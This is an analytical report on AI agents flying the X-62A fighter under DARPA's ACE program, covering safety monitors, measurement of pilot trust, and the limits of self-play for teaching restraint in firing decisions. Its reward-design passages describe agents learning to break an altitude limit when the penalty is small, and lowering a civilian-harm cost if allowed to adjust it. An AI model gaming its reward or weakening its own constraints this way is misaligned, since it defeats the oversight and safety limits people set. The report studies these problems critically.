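At least five agents reached the last stage, about half a dozen flights with simulated missiles in the fall of 2025. Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling over and pulling, but sometimes flew maneuvers he did not recognize as missile evasion. Once, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, so the crew floated out of their seats.

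A real jet flew that maneuver, so it was not just an artefact of the simulator, but the flight did not show whether it would defeat a missile. The participants agreed that the agents' skills had carried over to the jet. They judged this by whether the agents flew as they had in simulation, not by how many missiles they dodged, because some of the scenarios were impossible to survive. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed's description of the transfer as "robust" across more than 100 test points, though Lockheed was assessing its own work.

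### Seeing the opponent

The ACE flights tested whether an agent could fly a real jet more than whether it could find an opponent. According to AFCEA's *DARPA Partners With Cubic Defense in Air Combat Evolution Program*, the X-62A VISTA used precise position data from a training system made by Cubic, an ACE contractor. An enemy would not supply such data. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents among the things VISTA lacked.

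The Test Pilot School began to fill this gap in April 2026. The X-62A carried an infrared sensor, and an agent used the sensor's data to intercept a T-38, a small jet trainer. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that earlier tests often used simulated sensor data so engineers could study one problem at a time, and that the real data were noisy.

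These flights removed some of the help that agents had relied on since the AlphaDogfight Trials. But an intercept is simpler than a dogfight, and none of the accounts describes the T-38 trying to escape or fight back. The agent also only had to find a target and didn't have to decide whether it was an enemy.

### Three ways to impose a rule

If an agent must stay above 10,000 feet, its developers can put this rule in the reward, the controller or a separate monitor.

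| Where the rule is | What happens near 10,000 feet | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent tends to stay higher because going lower cost it points in training | Nothing stops it from going lower |
| Controller | Software changes the agent's command so that the jet levels off | The jet may respond in ways the agent has not practiced |
| Separate monitor | Software disconnects the agent and recovers the jet | The fight is over |

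A penalty works only if it is large enough. If a kill earns 1 point, dipping below the altitude floor loses 0.2, and dipping raises the chance of a kill from 50% to 80%, then by dipping the agent gains 0.3 points on average and loses 0.2, so it learns to dip. The developers can raise the penalty to 0.5, which makes dipping a net loss in this case. If they raise it too far, the agent may avoid low altitude altogether and give up fights it could have won safely.

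ACE combined rules in training with separate monitoring. Defense News reports that the 2020 agents had not been trained to follow safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The teams added structural limits before the live flights. Shield AI also trained its agents with the goal of "near-zero safety violations" of criteria that included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet of separation between aircraft, twice what the Air Force requires of its own pilots in practice fights. The company says it put constraints into training but doesn't explain how. It probably used a penalty in the reward.

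The Air Current describes the monitor as a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that checks more than 200 limits on the X-62A. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects whatever experimental software is flying, steadies the jet and hands it to the safety pilot. The system does not depend on why the agent did something, so it works as well for a neural network that nobody fully understands as for a conventional autopilot. APL wrote another layer of software that implemented the training rules. Before a flight in May 2024, its staff also monitored the rules in that software to catch problems.

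Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot and said the team deliberately left the safety trips unchanged. He called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. So at least at the start, the team's confidence was based on the monitor, the pilot and the test plan, not on the agents having learned to be safe.

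Public accounts of the ACE dogfights don't describe a controller that adjusted an agent's commands near a limit, but the Test Pilot School has tried one on the same jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a filter that keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a recovery maneuver immediately. For an altitude floor, this could mean rolling level and pulling up. As the margin left by that recovery shrinks, the filter mixes more of it into the pilot's command:

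command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × recovery command.

Far from the limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. At λ = 0.25, the jet gets three-quarters of the pilot's command and a quarter of the recovery command. At λ = 1, it gets only the recovery command.

Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot flew with the filter on and sometimes tried to break the limits. The filter enforced them every time. Singletary and colleagues say it can do the same with an AI agent, though these flights tested it only with a person. Unlike a monitor that disconnects the agent, the filter would let it keep fighting at the edge of what the rules allow. But the mathematical guarantee depends on a good model of the aircraft, and somebody still has to write each limit as a quantity that the computer can calculate.

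### What "no violations" covers

In DARPA's video about the 2023 flights, a speaker says that there were "no violations of the training rules" and that these rules codify airmen's safety and ethical norms. The Debrief attributes the statement to Valpiani, who told reporters that ACE used "trust" to mean complying with such norms while still achieving the aims of the fight.

Keeping these rules in a dogfight is an achievement. Valpiani pointed to dozens of midair collisions over the past few decades among F-16s and F/A-18s flown by trained pilots. Falco had routinely broken the separation and gun-angle rules. The rules also matter morally, since a pilot who ignores them risks killing a colleague.

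The rules that the sources describe, though, are numerical limits on separation, angle, altitude, load on the aircraft and position within the airspace. People had already chosen the minimum separation by weighing the value of realistic training against the danger of a collision. An agent that stays 1,000 feet away follows their judgment without needing to know why the distance matters.

The flights never required an agent to judge whether it should hold fire. The opponent was a fellow airman who had agreed to the fight, and neither side fired a real weapon. An agent could follow all of these rules and still shoot down an airliner with a broken radio, as long as it kept the required altitude and distance.

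The War Zone reports that the safety trips also prevent weapons use in "authorized scenarios", which presumably should read "unauthorized". Such a block makes an aircraft hold its fire, but someone has to tell the software which scenarios are authorized, and that is the difficult part in the case of the airliner.

It is also hard to know how much of the good record is due to the agents. The pilots never used their safety switch, but the safety trips work automatically. If a trip disconnects an agent just before it breaks a limit, the limit stays unbroken and the pilot doesn't need the switch. Officials have not said how often this happened in the dogfights. It may never have happened, in which case the record would be much stronger evidence that the agents had learned the rules.

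Even if agents flew 100 fights without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100. There is even less evidence about any single agent, because the teams changed the software almost daily and the flights tested many different versions. The flights are better evidence of whether this team could test agents safely than of how a particular agent would behave over thousands of flights.

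Valpiani said in the video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learning agents for systems that an aircraft needs to stay in the air. The X-62A gets around this because a person can always take over. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to do so when the monitor disconnects the agent, so its designers need a backup that can fly the aircraft home or at least keep it safe.

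### Who authorizes a shot

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while an agent flew it. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, describes the X-62A chasing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Kendall said afterward that he would trust the AI with the ability to launch weapons. His willingness to fly in the jet suggests he was confident it was safe, but a passenger can learn very little from an hour of maneuvering about how an agent would choose its targets.

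The question has not come up on the X-62A, because its agents have used only simulated weapons. The tests of April 2026 ended with the jet in position for an intercept. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel set of tests that month, with stronger safety rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users. The next upgrade will add a radar, which The Aviationist expects to show whether agents can identify threats as well as detect them, and how they respond with simulated missiles. Identifying threats would come closer to testing restraint than anything ACE flew, at least if some of the aircraft the agent detects are harmless.

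DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program (AIR) extends the work to longer-range combat with several aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists its aims as dealing with incomplete information, uncertainty and conditions that drift from those in training. They do not address who would approve a real shot. Aerospace America described AIR as ongoing in 2026. The Air Force has also been converting six F-16s into test aircraft under its VENOM project, which will let it test agents on more than one jet.

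Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen E fighter, announced in June 2025 that an agent from the German company Helsing had flown the aircraft on three flights, the last of them against a real Gripen D. The agent handled the maneuvering for a fight beyond visual range and then cued the pilot to fire, leaving the decision to the pilot. DARPA first described a similar division of labor for ACE, but here the agent also recommends when to fire. A pilot who gets used to good cues may start to follow them without much thought.

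The US Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will have no pilot aboard to cue. They include General Atomics' YFQ-42A, Anduril's YFQ-44A and Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A. The Aviationist describes early versions that taxi, take off, patrol and return by themselves, and release weapons after a person gives them a task. The person who gives the task may not approve each shot. A pilot might order a wingman to attack a particular aircraft, or to stop anything that crosses a given line, and the second order leaves far more of the judgment to the wingman.

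The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The War Zone reported in 2024 that the military insists a human will always be somewhere in the loop but expects the human's exact place in it to change.

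## How the program measured whether pilots trust the agent

Under ACE's plan, the agent would fly the dogfight while the pilot directed the wider battle. DARPA (2019) said this would turn pilots from aircraft operators into "mission battle commanders." Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) compared such a pilot to a team captain.

The plan works only if the pilot can stop watching the agent. If he spends 45 seconds of every minute checking that it is flying safely, he has only 15 seconds left for the battle and has gained very little by giving up the controls. If he never checks, nobody is supervising the fight. DARPA therefore made building and calibrating trust one of ACE's four main technical challenges, alongside making the agents better at fighting.

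### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. A pilot overtrusts an agent if he leaves it in control when he should take over, and undertrusts it if he takes over or keeps checking it when he should leave it alone.

These ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley wrote about the misuse and disuse of automation, and in 2004 John Lee and Katrina See published an influential review of how trust leads to both. The slides *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) apply these ideas to dogfighting. Taylor worked at SoarTech, which led the first phase of ACE's research on trust. He uses Lee and See's definition of trust, the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty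 and vulnerability.

Either mistake can kill people. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides from a society of air-safety investigators, discusses why crews are reluctant to use automation. Its example is a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 servicemen.

Taylor takes a formula for detecting both mistakes from a 2020 study by Okamura and Yamada. It compares three probabilities:

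- *P*auto, the chance that the agent will succeed at the task
- *P*man, the chance that the pilot would succeed by doing it himself
- *P*trust, the pilot's own estimate of *P*auto

The pilot overtrusts the agent when *P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto, meaning he thinks the agent is more likely to win than he is when it is actually less likely. He undertrusts it when *P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto. If he would win 50% of the time himself and puts the agent's chances at 70% when they are really 90%, he underestimates the agent, but this isn't undertrust under the formula because he still hands over the controls as he should.

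A pilot can be right about an agent on average and still rely on it at the wrong times, as these invented numbers show.

| Starting position | Agent's chance of winning | Pilot's own chance | Pilot's estimate of the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 90% | 70% | 60% | Undertrust |
| In front of the opponent | 30% | 50% | 60% | Overtrust |

If half the fights start each way, the agent wins 60% of them overall, as the pilot believes. But he takes the controls when the agent would have done better and lets the agent fly when he would have done better himself. Telling him the agent's overall record would not help. Taylor cites a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which people calibrated their trust better when a display continually updated the system's confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability.

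The formula leaves out the agent's main purpose, which is to free the pilot for other work. If a pilot would win 60% of fights himself and the agent would win 55%, he may still be right to hand over control, because he can use the time to direct four other aircraft. If he handed over control after overestimating the agent's win rate at 65%, he would count as overtrusting it, even though his choice was sensible.

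### The flights in Iowa

*P*trust is the hardest of the three to measure because it is a state of the pilot's mind. Asking him about it interrupts what he is doing, and what people report about their trust can be a poor guide to how they use a machine. ACE's researchers wanted to infer trust from the pilot's behavior and physical responses while he worked.

They did much of this in L-29s, two-seat jet trainers owned by the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (OPL). The laboratory already had a tool for calculating a pilot's mental workload in flight. OPL (2017) describes a study that used it in the L-29 with ten private pilots who had few flying hours. For ACE, the laboratory's director, Tom Schnell, wanted to know whether pilots trusted the AI or took the controls from it, according to Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*.

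Only human pilots moved the L-29's controls. Johns Hopkins APL, which advised ACE on assessing trust, explains that a test pilot sat in the back seat while another pilot, acting as the AI, flew combat maneuvers. *Automating Flight Control* gives a slightly different account, in which the AI generated the commands and a safety pilot carried them out. The laboratory may have used both methods at different times. Both would have let ACE study trust before any agent was ready to fly a jet. However, a test pilot who knew that a colleague was at the controls had a good reason to relax that was unrelated to the agent.

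Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) published the main results in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Nine test pilots took part in an experiment of nine short combat scenarios in live flight. In each, the pilot worked on a mission manager's task while monitoring the agent that was supposedly flying his aircraft against an adversary. The researchers tracked his eyes, calculated his workload during the flight and scored his performance on the task.

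They identified three possible signs of trust:

- **Disengagement.** The pilot turns the agent off.
- **Cross-checking.** The pilot looks away from his own task to check on the agent. The researchers expressed this as a ratio.
- **Mental workload.** A pilot who worries about the agent has more to think about.

The three signs agreed well enough with traditional questionnaires for Highland and colleagues to treat them as potential real-time measures of trust. The Air Force Test Pilot School funded the study and supplied its nine pilots. That is a small sample, and test pilots are an unusual group because they fly unproven aircraft for a living. A squadron pilot might check the agent far more often, or not know what to look for.

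Having several signs also helps because each is ambiguous by itself. A pilot may ignore the agent because he trusts it or because his other task has overwhelmed him. If he rarely looks up, does his task well and has a low workload, trust is the more likely explanation. A rise in workload may indicate distrust, but it may also come from the flight itself. In a master's thesis supervised by Schnell, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to learn how workload changes with the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the information in the cockpit. If a close pass raises every pilot's workload, researchers have to allow for that before they interpret a rise as distrust.

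The most important limit, which Highland and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. They could estimate whether a pilot trusted the agent more in one fight than in another, but not whether the extra trust was justified.

In a later experiment, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a new attention calibration system, meant to change how pilots divide their attention. Pilots again worked on combat tasks during live maneuvers while a simulated agent appeared to fly. They did better at their tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the agent more with the system on than without it. DARPA paid for part of the work under ACE.

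Better performance with less effort is a good result and fits the program's purpose. The rise in trust is harder to judge. It was an improvement if the pilots had trusted the agent too little, but if their trust was already about right, the system raised it too far. Researchers could find out which happened by making the agent fly badly in some fights and seeing whether the pilots trusted it less in those.

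### What a takeover can tell

Self-driving car companies report miles per disengagement, the average distance a car covers before its human supervisor takes over. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) proposed a similar measure, hours per disengagement, for combat aircraft. He had left DARPA by then and was running operational tests of the F-35.

He was worried about how little flying the agents had done. By his count, carmakers had worked for 20 years on the steps between partial and full automation, driving thousands of vehicles hundreds of millions of miles. The Air Force had one aircraft, the X-62A, and very few flight hours. He cited an estimate that a self-driving car needs to drive 275 million miles to prove it is at least as trustworthy as a human driver. A single jet flying nonstop at 550 miles an hour would take 57 years to cover that distance. The right figure for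 a fighter would be different, but he had reason to want squadrons of test aircraft.

Hours per disengagement depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 10 serious mistakes in 100 hours and the pilot takes over each time, for a score of 10. A year later, the pilot takes over only twice in another 100 hours, and the score rises to 50. The agent may have stopped making eight of the mistakes, or it may still make all 10 while the pilot, who has grown used to it, fails to notice eight of them, so calibrated trust and overtrust can produce the same score. Javorsek noted a warning from the research organization RAND that miles alone are not enough and that operators need to be engaged. His slides pair the takeover count with eye tracking in the pilot's helmet while a second task divides the pilot's attention.

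The pilots did not use the safety switch in the X-62A dogfights, but this is just as ambiguous as evidence that they trusted the agent. A pilot may leave an agent in control because he trusts the automatic safety trips, which safety pilot Bill Gray told The Air Current "protect the airplane very, very well."

### SoarTech's display

SoarTech tried to build the complete loop, in which a computer estimates how much the pilot trusts the agent, compares that with how much he should, and changes what he sees. The first part was a statistical model of trust. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reports that the company combined physiological data with data on pilots' interactions with the system. Taylor's list of possible signals includes heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements, takeovers and attention to other tasks. SoarTech says it uses machine learning to train the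 model on data from experts, including their questionnaire answers, so that the model can track changes in trust during a session.

Pilots tried the display in virtual reality, where it overlaid the speed, altitude and heading they would normally see in a helmet. One ring was orange when the agent was flying and green when the pilot was. SoarTech interviewed pilots about what they would want to know and added three cues.

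- **The state of the fight.** A marker showed whether the agent judged itself to be on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive, and which way the fight was moving.
- **The chance of winning.** "W30: 75" meant a 75% chance of a win in the next 30 seconds. A separate program worked this out from the agent's record in similar situations, so the pilot didn't have to take the agent's word for it.
- **The next maneuver.** An arrow showed the direction and strength of a turn some seconds ahead, and a voice gave a warning if the turn would be especially hard.

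The pilots found the first cue useful, though some wanted it only when the agent was on the defensive. That preference matches Okamura and Yamada's advice to show a cue only when trust clearly needs correcting. The maneuver warning wasn't fully working when the pilots tried it. SoarTech expected it to matter more in a real jet, where a 9 g turn can injure a pilot who hasn't braced for it.

The chance of winning caused the most trouble. Taylor reports that it was hard to calculate and useful only if reliable. To check it, engineers would have to collect many moments when the display read 75 and see whether the agent won about three-quarters of those fights within the next 30 seconds. ACE's developers changed their agents constantly, and each change made earlier fights a weaker guide to later ones. The agents also reassessed the fight several times a second, so SoarTech had to slow the numbers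 down enough for a person to read them. Agents from different developers did not all supply the same data.

Two of Taylor's conclusions apply well beyond this display. A poor display can reduce trust in an agent that is flying well, so researchers may blame the agent for the display's faults. A system that calibrates trust also "must sometimes tell user to trust the system less."

The slides presenting these early findings did not include the number of pilots or a measure of how much the cues improved calibration. Halldale described comparing pilots' trust with the agents' real ability as the next step. So at the end of its first phase, ACE had a way to estimate pilots' trust but had not yet shown that this trust was calibrated.

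### The missing results

DARPA says the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" in simulators in late January 2023 to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned, and planned trust-calibration flights in the X-62A for later that year. Neither DARPA nor the school appears to have published results from the capstone or confirmed that the flights took place.

Outsiders can't fill the gap themselves, because they would need the agents' real success rate, which officials have withheld.

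Later work outside ACE comes closer to testing calibration, because the researchers controlled how reliable the machine was. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator, each commanding four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defenses. In every mission, a tablet showed five possible targets, some of them decoys, with a confidence score for each. A score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. The scores were accurate for all five targets in one mission, misleading for all five in another, and misleading for three of the five in the other two. Participants could check a score against the individual aircraft's sensor data, and they rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout, with a reminder after 45 seconds.

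Scielzo and Lin conclude that these simple ratings are a good indicator of trust. The body signals were a weaker indicator, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless data from the wrist sensors, leaving mainly heart-rate measurements. A real cockpit is also largely metal, and hard turns raise the heart rate regardless of trust.

### A system pilots learned to like

F-16 pilots have had another form of automation for much longer, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS). When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to ASASI, development began by 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted the system even though it could save their lives. By 2017, it had four confirmed saves. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports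 that the first save happened over Syria.

Researchers studied pilots' trust in the system from test flights into daily use. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) examined how culture, organization and the system's capabilities affected test pilots' trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) examined the system's reliability and its "nuisance budget," roughly how many needless activations pilots will tolerate. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) reported a survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, conducted after the Air Force installed the system across the F-16 fleet. Trust varied with the pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation. *A Longitudinal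 Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a study planned to follow them over time.

In Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher on these studies, says pilots changed their minds because they came to appreciate that the system could save them, "and not only that, but it does not interfere very often." The second part matters because few pilots will ever need saving, but any pilot can be annoyed by a system that takes over during a low pass the pilot has under control.

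This evidence is stronger than ACE's in several ways. It comes from many more pilots, who were ordinary squadron members relying on a finished system with their lives at stake. Investigators can also reconstruct a save and work out whether the aircraft would have hit the ground, so pilots could base their trust on the system's record.

But Auto-GCAS has one narrow job and interrupts the pilot's flying for only a few seconds at a time, so he can trust it without supervising it. In ACE the agent flies, and the pilot has to decide when to interrupt. Javorsek thought the Air Force should build up to full autonomy through features like Auto-GCAS, as carmakers did with cruise control and lane keeping. The history of Auto-GCAS supports him, but it also suggests that pilots' trust may take far longer to develop than the agents do.

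Trust can also rise or fall over time. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, flown between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, to see how crews' trust formed, held steady or fell. A few flights in an L-29 can't show whether pilots who trust an agent in the first week will still check it after more than a year.

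### What the pilot trusts the agent to do

A pilot who says he trusts an agent may mean that he expects it to win, to keep the safety limits, or to attack only what it should. He can believe any one of these without the others. Gray flew with agents he considered unproven because he was confident about the safety limits. Another pilot could be sure that an agent will win and stay above 10,000 feet, but not know whether it would attack an airliner with a broken radio.

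| Evidence | Trust that it will win | Trust that it will keep safety limits | Trust that it will attack only what it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers, glances and workload (Highland and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but mixed with trust that it will win | No |
| SoarTech's chance of winning (Taylor) | Yes | No | No |
| SoarTech's maneuver warning (Taylor) | No | In part | No |
| Interviews about Auto-GCAS (Ho and colleagues) | No | Yes, for hitting the ground | No |
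| Drone missions in a simulator (Scielzo and Lin) | No | No | In part |

The L-29 measurements don't easily show whether a pilot who looks up from his task during a hard turn is worried about losing the fight or about hitting the other aircraft. Researchers could ask him afterward, or compare a fight in which the agent is flying safely but losing with one in which it is winning but flying too close to the other aircraft.

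The flights couldn't measure whether pilots trusted the agent to choose a target, because the scenario had only one adversary and everyone involved knew who he was. *Automating Flight Control* reports that ACE's simulated team fights included restrictions against hitting friendly aircraft. But if the simulator labels each aircraft as friend or enemy, the agent only has to obey the label.

Scielzo and Lin's experiment comes closest, since a pilot who trusted a bad score could attack a decoy. That mistake wasted a weapon but killed nobody. The simulated sea also had fishing boats, some of which turned hostile. Participants had to steer around the hostile boats but did not have to decide whether to shoot at one.

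The formula has the same gap. "Success" could include leaving an airliner alone, but then someone has to know how often the agent would do that, and neither the agents' wins nor their clean safety record shows this. Reinerman-Jones, SoarTech's senior scientist, said that "AI that is trusted is the future for legal, moral, and ethical autonomy," but a pilot's trust can't make an attack lawful. If he has good reason to trust the agent's flying and extends that trust to its choice of targets, he may be less likely to catch an unlawful attack.

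It isn't known how readily pilots who trust one of a machine's abilities would trust another. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an Air Force simulator study of 13 fighter pilots in which one unreliable drone did not make the pilots distrust the others. That suggests pilots can judge each drone separately, but it concerns distrust spreading between machines, not trust spreading between one machine's abilities. Lyons, who worked on this study too, said it needed replication.

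### Whether ACE could create too much trust

DARPA usually summarizes ACE's purpose as increasing pilots' trust in the agent. A program could meet that goal and still leave pilots worse off. If an agent wins 50% of its fights and a pilot's estimate of its win rate rises from 50% to 80%, he trusts it more but his estimate is less accurate. The people running the program also had an interest in finding that trust had increased, since the services are unlikely to buy an agent that pilots refuse to use.

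The program planned from early on to calibrate pilots' trust. DARPA (2020) says it would "predict, measure, calibrate, and increase" trust. Javorsek contrasted calibrated trust with blind faith in the title of his talk, and SoarTech accepted that its display would sometimes have to lower a pilot's trust. Increasing trust is also the right aim if pilots start with too little, as they did with Auto-GCAS.

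The reply is convincing about what the researchers intended, but the published results support it less well. Highland and colleagues had not yet separated appropriate trust from other kinds, and Smith and Schnell report higher trust as a benefit of their system. The best answer to the objection would be evidence that pilots trust an agent less after it becomes less reliable, but no published ACE experiment shows this.

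ACE's measurements are also likely to detect undertrust sooner than overtrust. A pilot who undertrusts the agent looks up too often, works harder and neglects his other task, all of which shows up in data from an ordinary flight. A pilot who overtrusts it seems relaxed and does his task well until the agent makes a mistake. To detect overtrust, researchers have to deliberately include agent mistakes in the test, including cases in which the agent flies perfectly toward an aircraft it should leave alone.

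## Why self-play has no score for restraint

To train an agent to leave some aircraft alone, developers need a score that falls when the agent attacks them. The AlphaDogfight Trials had no such score and did not need one, because each fight involved two aircraft, both there to fight. A 1994 shootdown better shows what goes into a real decision to fire.

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The fullest account of the decision to fire is *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's inquiry by GAO, the agency that investigates for the US Congress.

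A coalition had banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, and the F-15s went in ahead of other aircraft to check that the area was clear. Their pilots found two helicopters on radar and tried and failed to identify them electronically. They reported this twice to the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that controlled flights in the area. The crew knew that Black Hawks were flying there but did not tell the pilots.

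The rules then required the pilots to identify the helicopters by sight. Each made one pass at a speed, height and distance that gave him little chance of seeing their markings. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter that Iraq flew. His wingman could not positively identify them but didn't tell him.

A standing order also required pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, a post aboard the AWACS with the authority to stop an intercept. The F-15 pilots knew about the order but did not make the report. Shortly before the shootdown, the command element, fearing a trap, had told F-15 pilots to "knock off" an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, and they had at first ignored it. About a week before the shootdown, the director of operations had reminded fighter pilots to make these reports.

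Officials from the operation told GAO they saw no reason for the pilots' urgency. If the officials were right, the pilots would have lost very little by making another pass, even if the helicopters had been Iraqi.

In the intercept, the two F-15s found and destroyed both targets and took no damage. They would have earned a perfect score under APL's scoring rule, which counted only damage.

### What the dogfight supplied

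DeMay and colleagues thought reinforcement learning suited the trials because the simulator was fast and the game had fixed rules that developers could turn into rewards. Developers training an agent to decide when to hold fire would lack most of these advantages.

| In the simulated dogfight | In a decision to hold fire |
|---|---|
| The other aircraft is always the enemy | Who is in the other aircraft is often the main question |
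| Everyone agrees on what counts as winning | People disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is |
| The result comes within 300 seconds | The pilot may never learn whether he was right |
| The opponent learns to exploit mistakes | A civilian is not trying to exploit anything |
| Millions of fights cost little | Millions of simulated encounters cost little, but the civilians in them are invented |

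Pilots get worse feedback when they hold fire than when they shoot. The Air Force learned of its mistake on the day of the shootdown because the dead were on its own side. A pilot who lets an unknown aircraft go may never find out whether it was hostile. Records of real encounters therefore contain much more about the shots pilots took than about the ones they rightly declined.

Even when the facts are known, people can take years to agree on what they mean. The Air Force's board had 42 days and blamed a chain of events that ran from commanders' unclear guidance to the wingman's silence. More than three years later, after over 160 interviews, GAO found that the board had misjudged why the electronic identification failed and had wrongly described the command element as unable to stop the encounter. The military investigated 14 officers and court-martialed one, who was acquitted. Everyone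 could agree the outcome was terrible, but a learning agent also needs to know which choice to change and by how much.

The lack of a suitable opponent is harder to notice. Suppose the agent trains against enemies that learn to disguise themselves as airliners. They will learn to exploit an agent that holds fire too readily, and it will lose fights until it changes. But no opponent gains anything when the agent fires too readily at real airliners, so none learns to provoke that mistake. Unless the developers add a penalty for shooting civilians, competition pushes the agent only toward firing.

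Easy repetition is the part of self-play that carries over best to training restraint. A simulator could run the 1994 intercept thousands of times with different weather, speeds and radio failures. But it would have few real encounters to copy, because mistaken shootdowns are rare and differ greatly from one another.

### The price of a mistake

A penalty for shooting civilians has to have a size. Suppose an agent meets an unknown aircraft that is hostile with probability *p* and otherwise civilian. It earns 1 point for shooting a hostile aircraft and loses 1 for letting one go. It loses *c* points for shooting a civilian and scores 0 for leaving one alone. The average score for shooting is

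*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

and the average score for holding fire is −*p*. Shooting is better when the first of these is larger, which simplifies to

*p* > *c* / (2 + *c*).

When *c* is 10, shooting one civilian aircraft cancels the reward for destroying ten hostile ones. The table shows the threshold for three values of *c* and what happens when the agent is 90% sure the aircraft is hostile.

| *c* | Shoot if *p* is above | Average score for shooting at *p* = 0.9 | Average score for holding fire at *p* = 0.9 | Most that a conclusive second look is worth |
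|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | −9.1 | −0.9 | 1.8 |

At 90% certainty, the agent shoots if *c* is 10 and holds fire if *c* is 100, even though its ability to see, fly and aim is the same in both cases. The value of *c* also determines how hard the agent tries to identify what it sees. An agent that looked again and learned the truth would average 0.9 points, minus any points lost by waiting. If *c* is 1, the second look is worth at most 0.1 points, so even a small risk in waiting makes it a bad choice. If *c* is 10, the second look is worth ten times as much.

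Self-play, or any good method of learning by trial and error, can find the best policy for each of these values. An agent trained with *c* at 10 would learn to shoot when the chance that an aircraft was hostile, judging by the signs, was above about 83%, without being given the formula. But training can't show whether 10 was the right number, because it compares policies by their scores, and the developers use *c* to calculate those scores. If they let the agent adjust *c* to get a higher score, it would lower *c* to zero, or below zero if it could, since it would then earn points for shooting civilians.

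The laws of war don't set the number either. They forbid attacks in which commanders expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they give no numerical ratio for weighing the two. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

Some kinds of restraint don't fit the formula. Enemy airmen parachuting from a disabled aircraft are certainly hostile, so *p* is 1. The threshold is below 1 for every value of *c*, so shooting them always scores higher. To get the right answer, the developers would have to change the reward for shooting an enemy in that situation. They would have to do the same for an opponent who has given up and turned for home, and they would first have to decide which opponents count as having given up.

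### Where the probability comes from

An agent in a simulator also learns *p* from the mix of aircraft its developers put there. For example, suppose 90% of hostile aircraft ignore a radio call, and so do 5% of civilian ones. If half the aircraft in training are hostile, a silent one is hostile about 95% of the time, and an agent with *c* at 10 learns to shoot it. If only one in 100 aircraft is hostile in the real world, a silent one is hostile only about 15% of the time. The agent should then hold fire even with *c* at 1, but it has learned in training that a silent aircraft is almost certainly hostile.

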